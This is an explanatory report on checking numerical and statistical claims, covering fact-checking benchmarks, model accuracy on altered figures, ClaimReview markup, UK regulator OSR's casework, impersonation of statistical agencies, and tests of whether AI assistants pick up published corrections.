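The main test collection for numerical claims is QuanTemp, published in 2024. It contains about 15,500 real claims that fact-checkers had judged true, false or conflicting. The best system in the original paper scored 58 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that gives each of the three verdicts equal weight, so a system cannot score well just by recognising false claims. CheckThat!, an annual contest for fact-checking software, added a task on numerical claims in 2025. An entry that scored 57 on the English data finished in the top four.

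*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) reports that numerical claims remain harder for language models than other claims. The contest now asks systems to spend more computation on each claim and give reasons for the verdict. One entry, described in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), ranks several lines of reasoning about the same claim.

Aarnes and Setty (2026) report the most informative results from that year in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*. They changed the numbers in QuanTemp claims and gave each model the evidence that belongs to the claim. The table shows how often each model accepted the original true claims and how often it rejected the altered versions that were false.

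| Model | True claims accepted | Altered claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on original claims only | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on original and altered claims | 93% | 98% |

The third row shows why one accuracy score isn't enough to go on when buying a fact-checking tool. That model did very well on ordinary true claims but accepted more than nine in ten of the altered ones, so it almost certainly wasn't comparing the numbers with the evidence. Training on altered examples fixed this in a model small enough to run cheaply.

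GPT-5.4 Pro's 74% score was pulled down by claims whose digits the researchers had replaced with "#" signs. The model caught only 17% of these, compared with 90% of claims in which the number had been replaced with a random one. The researchers counted the masked claims as false, although a fact-checker might call them uncheckable. Leaving them out raises the score to about 87%. The model also rejected more than one in five true claims, which is harder to excuse because it had been given the right evidence. A year earlier, *NumPert* (2025) found that every model tested was vulnerable to altered numbers, with masking and negative numbers among the worst cases.

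Real checks are harder than this test because the checker has to find the evidence, and the verdict is often something other than true or false. Aarnes and Setty reduced the verdicts to those two, neither of which fits the claim about two-year waits.

In another 2026 task, software had to write the whole fact-checking article. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) reports that the winner among 11 teams averaged 0.546 out of 1 over four measures. The winner scored 0.671 for the accuracy and completeness of its citations, and the runner-up scored 0.299. A draft with citations that unreliable gives an editor little help, because someone has to check each one.

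### ClaimReview

ClaimReview is a schema.org format that lets fact-checkers label their articles for software. The label records the claim, who made it and when, who checked it, and the rating. A search engine can then identify a page headed "800,000 Scots are waiting for treatment" as a check of the claim rather than an assertion of it.

For years, Google used these labels to show the claim and its verdict beneath search results. In June 2025 it announced that it would drop this and several other special displays that it considered little used. The change did not affect how pages rank, and Google kept Fact Check Explorer, a separate search tool that reads the same markup. But few people know the tool exists, so most lost the only place where they saw the labels.

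Google's decision doesn't stop AI assistants from reading the markup, and they never depended on the display. The indirect effect may matter more. Adding the code takes work and publishers now get less in return, so fewer new checks may carry it, which would leave fewer labelled verdicts for assistants to consult. The evidence that markup makes assistants more likely to cite a page was already weak.

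The fields that Google asked for in this format have no place for a statistic's series, reference period or vintage, so a rating can stay in place after the data behind it are out of date. Rating scales also differ between publishers, and "Mostly True" from one may correspond to "missing context" from another. Fact-checkers who want an AI assistant to get their verdict right should put it in the visible text near the top, with the correct figure and its date. Full Fact's page on the 800,000 claim does most of this, stating the claim and the verdict in plain sentences at the start.

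### Assistants as fact-checkers

People already paste claims into chatbots and ask whether they are true. This is useful because an assistant replies in seconds, in many languages, and about claims that fact-checkers will never have time to check. Models explain definitions much better than they retrieve values, and the waiting times claim depends on definitions. An assistant that found the ONS article could tell a user why the two countries' lists do not match. In Full Fact's tests, leading models avoided the central false claims, though their information was often out of date.

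One objection is that a strong model rejected many true claims in the benchmark tests, even when it had the correct evidence. Another is that a user who asks only "is this true?" gives the assistant good reason to do the division, confirm the 28 and stop.

In a randomised experiment, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested how AI fact checks affect readers (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2024). They showed people political headlines, some with a verdict from ChatGPT. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact checks by humans did. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, people believed that headline less, and when it was unsure about a false one, people believed that headline more. The model is now old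 and the headlines were not about statistics, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about current products. Readers' response to unsure verdicts is more likely to carry over to current products and to statistical claims, which often warrant such verdicts.

A newsroom can check a claim more safely by using the assistant to find the series and the agency's notes on comparability, then having a journalist open those pages and do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet. A member of the public who wants a quick check will get a more useful reply by asking the assistant what the figure counts and whether the agency advises against the comparison.

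## Correcting false, outdated and misused figures

A fact-checker's verdict does not stop a wrong figure from circulating. The agency the figure is attributed to can comment publicly, ask the speaker to withdraw the claim, change its own pages, or complain to whoever displays the number. AI assistants are the hardest to reach by any of these routes.

### The right to comment

Principle 4 of the UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics permits an agency to comment on misuse of statistics but does not oblige it to. An agency that comments may have to contradict the minister who sets its budget. World Statistics Day's 2020 article *Misuse of statistics* urges agencies to use the principle, on the grounds that false statistics lead to worse decisions and to deaths.

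The UK Statistics Authority's code requires British producers of official statistics to point out likely misinterpretations, and to clarify what their statistics mean when others misuse them.

### How the British regulator handles a complaint

Anyone can send a concern to OSR, the regulator that accredits British statistics. OSR calls investigating these concerns casework. Staff check that the concern is within OSR's remit, then usually contact the organisation that made the claim or produced the data. OSR replies privately or publishes a letter, and logs the case either way. It does not generally comment on the media's own use of statistics, and refers those complaints to the press and broadcasting regulators.

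*Our Interventions Policy*, from the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), defines a claim as misleading if, on a question of significant public interest, it conveys something "that the wider relevant statistical evidence would not support". An accurate claim can therefore still be misleading. OSR makes most of its interventions privately. Before elections, it comments publicly only if a statement is wrong or misleading enough to affect the political debate significantly.

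Since October 2025, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) has judged such cases against its Standards for the Public Use of Statistics, Data and Wider Analysis. These cover speeches, press releases and social media posts by public bodies, including ministers and their advisers. OSR's *Annual review of casework 2025/26* (2026) describes cases involving each of the three standards.

**Equality of access** means that everyone should be able to see the figures behind a public claim. If a minister quotes an unpublished number, the department should publish it, ideally the same day. In October 2025 a newspaper reported City Hall figures showing that American visits to London had risen by 8% in a year. OSR could not find the analysis, which City Hall had given to a journalist on request. City Hall published it after OSR got in touch.

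**Supporting understanding** rules out cherry-picking and misleading presentation. In November 2025 the Conservative Party posted a bar chart on X of new homes in England under each party. The Conservative bar was about twice as tall as the Labour one, although the Conservative figure (221,409) was only 6% higher than the Labour figure (208,600), so the vertical axis must have started at about 196,000 instead of zero. The "Labour" year also included three months of Conservative government. OSR contacted the party, which did not amend the chart.

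**Decision making and leadership** means taking advice from professional analysts before using a figure. In December 2025 Welsh Labour posted that the Welsh Government had delivered 100,000 apprenticeships in the current parliamentary term. Medr, the body that publishes the official count, had reported 77,385 in its August release. Medr alerted OSR and published newer figures, which confirmed the total was still below 100,000. The party deleted the post.

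Neither party had a duty to comply, because political parties are not public bodies. OSR intervenes through letters, private advice and public statements, so the outcome depends on how much the recipient minds being corrected.

### Three weeks to close a case

OSR considered 167 cases in the year to March 2026, down from 219 the year before. Members of the public raised about half, and OSR found a quarter through its own monitoring. It sent 111 private responses and 19 public ones, and did not respond to another 34 enquiries. Three cases were still open in late May.

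The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) took a median of 22 days to close a case, according to its *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). The casework review, published a month earlier, gives 24 days. The three open cases do not explain the difference, because closing them could only have raised the median. Both figures are higher than the 2024/25 median of 13 days. OSR attributes the increase to more complex cases. Complaints about the quality or reliability of statistics, which require staff to examine data and methods, rose from 20% of the total to 33%.

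How quickly false figures spread is much less well documented. The evidence comes from single cases and suggests hours or days. OpenAI's crawler found the invented statistics on stateglobe.com within minutes. The Conservative chart reached 3.3 million views on X. OSR's election pages, including 15 explainers on subjects such as health and migration, had about 1,800 views in total by polling day in May 2026. The chart had more than a thousand times as many views, though the two counts aren't equivalent because a view on X may be a glance while scrolling.

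A case that takes 22 days lasts for half of an election campaign. Between 26 March and 7 May 2026, OSR opened 38 cases. Of these, 22 concerned the elections, and nine of those were outside its statutory remit. OSR secured a correction to an emissions figure in the Scottish National Party's manifesto.

OSR reaches a large audience mainly when journalists repeat its findings. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, published OSR's view of the housing chart beside a version with a proper axis. Publishing guidance before the claims start also saves time, but OSR's warning against comparing waiting lists between UK nations did not stop the health secretary from doing so in April.

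### Figures published in an agency's name

Some false figures have no real statistic behind them. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking organisation, describes a video with Eurostat's branding claiming that 64% of European women named Ukrainians as the group they most feared in public. Eurostat had published no such data. Earlier fakes attributed to Eurostat included a claim that 77% of Europeans believed in Russian national unity. StopFake attributes the tactic to actors linked to Russia.

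Euronews (2026) lists Eurostat among the brands that a Russian disinformation campaign imitated during the Winter Olympics in Milan. Researchers counted about 60 posts, compared with 190 during the Paris games. One clip, which copied a Canadian broadcaster and the voice of a real reporter, passed a million views before the broadcaster confirmed it was fake.

Brazil's statistical agency, IBGE, responds to fakes on its own news site. In May 2026 a message circulating on social media cited an IBGE survey and ranked the town of Torres seventh in Brazil for its homeless population. IBGE (2026) denied the claim in its headline and explained that it does not produce municipal rankings of homeless people, so the denial also covers any similar ranking invented later. IBGE (2025) had used the same approach the previous August, when it announced that it carries out no electoral polls and that any contact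 about one in its name is fake.

People who follow the usual advice to check the agency's website can be misled if someone else controls the site. News Central's *NBS Website Hacked, Warns Public Against Fake Reports* covers an attack on Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics. The bureau used its X account to tell people to disregard any report on the site until the site was restored. Digital signatures would help in such cases, unless the attackers had also taken the signing key.

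Impostors also try to get data from the public. The Australian Bureau of Statistics warned in *Increasing your safety online* (2026) that callers were using a fake contact number to pose as its staff and ask for personal information. In the same month as the Torres ranking, IBGE reported a website that used its logo for a similar purpose. Such scams give people a good reason to refuse genuine interviewers when many surveys already get too few responses.

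### Whether corrections reach AI assistants

In August 2026 Full Fact published a test comparing AI models' answers before and after its fact checks appeared. From February, its reporters had written a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok just before the fact check was published, then again afterwards.

Full Fact identified 39 major errors in five months, of which the models made 33 before it published its articles and six after. Five of the six repeated an earlier mistake. In the sixth, Grok stopped repeating a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. Other errors disappeared. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window later rejected it, and several corrected answers cited Full Fact's article.

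So assistants often pick up a published correction, at least when they can search. We can't tell how often from the test, because Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked. The test also had no comparison group of claims without a fact check, so some answers may have improved because of other news coverage or by chance. None of the 39 errors concerned a statistic. Most were about images and videos, where the correction is not outnumbered by thousands of pages that repeat an old official value.

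OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface, not the consumer product, and had given the model links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its consumer site "consistently debunked" the claims when it retested them. The point about developer interfaces is fair. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, so the retest doesn't show what users saw before the corrections appeared. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Google models tested, also made two of the errors that persisted.

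Models that cannot search do much worse. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that the OECD cites. A small ChatGPT model graded research papers that had been retracted, corrected or given a published warning, and it never mentioned a retraction. The model saw only titles and abstracts, and the prompt asked it to judge quality, not to check for retractions. In a second experiment, the researchers asked whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and the model said yes about two thirds of the time.

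Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three offline models whether each of 161 well-publicised papers had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, but the models said no in 82% to 88% of cases. They often explained that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, so they were apparently relying on the text they were given and not recalling the news.

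Legal corrections resemble statistical ones more closely, because the uncorrected text is also official. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, studied corrigenda, the notices in which the EU states what one of its laws should have said. The study asked five models 59 questions about corrected passages without giving them any documents. The models gave neither version in more than half of their answers, and the uncorrected version in 45% of the rest.

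Gracia then showed the models both versions side by side. Without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each passage had its date and a label identifying it as the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly in 99% to 100% of cases. The labels made the task easy, but an agency can supply them. The study is small, another AI model did nearly all the marking, and Gracia's company sells related tools.

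He also searched web data used for training and found at least 124 of 1,764 corrected errors still in circulation, 113 of them on sites outside the EU's institutions. Fixing the agency's own page is therefore not enough. Some false figures are repeated for years, even in reputable reference works. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found such "zombie statistics" in a small check of assistants' answers.

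An agency that corrects a figure should state the old value, the new value and the date of each in one sentence. For the British inflation error of 2025, it might read: "The ONS published 3.5% for April 2025 in May and announced in June that the correct rate was 3.4%." The same sentence should appear on the original release, because people who search for the old number will find that release. The agency can also send it to the main republishers and to the editors of the relevant Wikipedia article.

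Corrections need proofreading too. In its casework review, OSR misquotes the health secretary's claim about two-year waits as comparing Scotland with Wales, when it compared Scotland with England. OSR also dates the launch of its code to November 2026, five months after the review came out. An AI assistant that relied on the review would repeat both errors and link to the regulator as the source.

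### Reporting an error to an AI company

The main AI assistants let users mark an answer as bad and add a comment. This helps companies find patterns across millions of answers, but an agency that reports a wrong unemployment rate this way is unlikely to get a reply or a deadline for a correction. Full Fact got further by contacting the companies as a journalist would. OpenAI replied that it took the examples seriously, Google retested the claims, and X did not respond about Grok.

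A complaint is more likely to succeed if the company can reproduce the error. The complaint should include the product, the date, the exact question, the full answer with its links, the official value, and when the agency published that value. An agency should test the consumer product, since both OpenAI and Google dismissed results from developer interfaces.

No law in Britain, the EU or the United States seems to oblige a company to correct a wrong official statistic in a chatbot's answer. EU data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected, but a national inflation rate is not about any one person. The accuracy requirements in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Thelwall and colleagues discuss two other legal routes in connection with retracted research, but neither fits an error such as a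 growth rate that is half a point too low. Someone injured by a false answer would have to prove that the answer caused the injury, and a defamation claim would require proof of fault.

### Who should do the work

The OECD wants statistical offices to look after their figures all the way from producer to reader. There is a good case for this, because only the agency knows immediately when a figure is superseded and which comparisons it cannot support, so an AI company has to learn these things from the agency. People who get a wrong figure with an agency's name on it may also blame the agency. And Gracia's experiment suggests that simply labelling the old and new versions clearly can make a large difference to a model that reads them.

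Full Fact argues that no independent body systematically checks whether AI services give accurate, timely and consistent information, and it is building a benchmark to do so. A company that tests its own assistant has little reason to publish bad results. An independent auditor could also compare assistants using one method and agree in advance which products to test, which would have settled much of the argument over the August results. Full Fact would gain from the arrangement it proposes. Its benchmark could expose faults, but only the company can change what its assistant answers, and the benchmark could not compel it to.

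A small statistical office could object to the OECD's view on grounds of cost and fairness. If it asked five assistants 50 questions ten times each, one person would need more than a working week to check the 2,500 answers at a minute apiece. The office would have to repeat this in each of the country's languages, and again whenever a company changed its product. Taxpayers would be paying to find faults in commercial products whose makers need not reply. Even OSR, which regulates one of the world's larger statistical systems, handled only 167 cases in a year.

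The objection is convincing about monitoring but not about publishing. Only the office itself can write the dated correction or the note on the old release, and an office that cannot afford to do this had a problem before chatbots existed. The repeated questioning is better done by one auditor for many countries. If 30 small offices each gave the auditor ten questions and kept the answers up to date, the auditor would have a 300-question test and each office would have a few hours' work a year. Each AI company would also need to name a person responsible for responding to the auditor's findings by a deadline.
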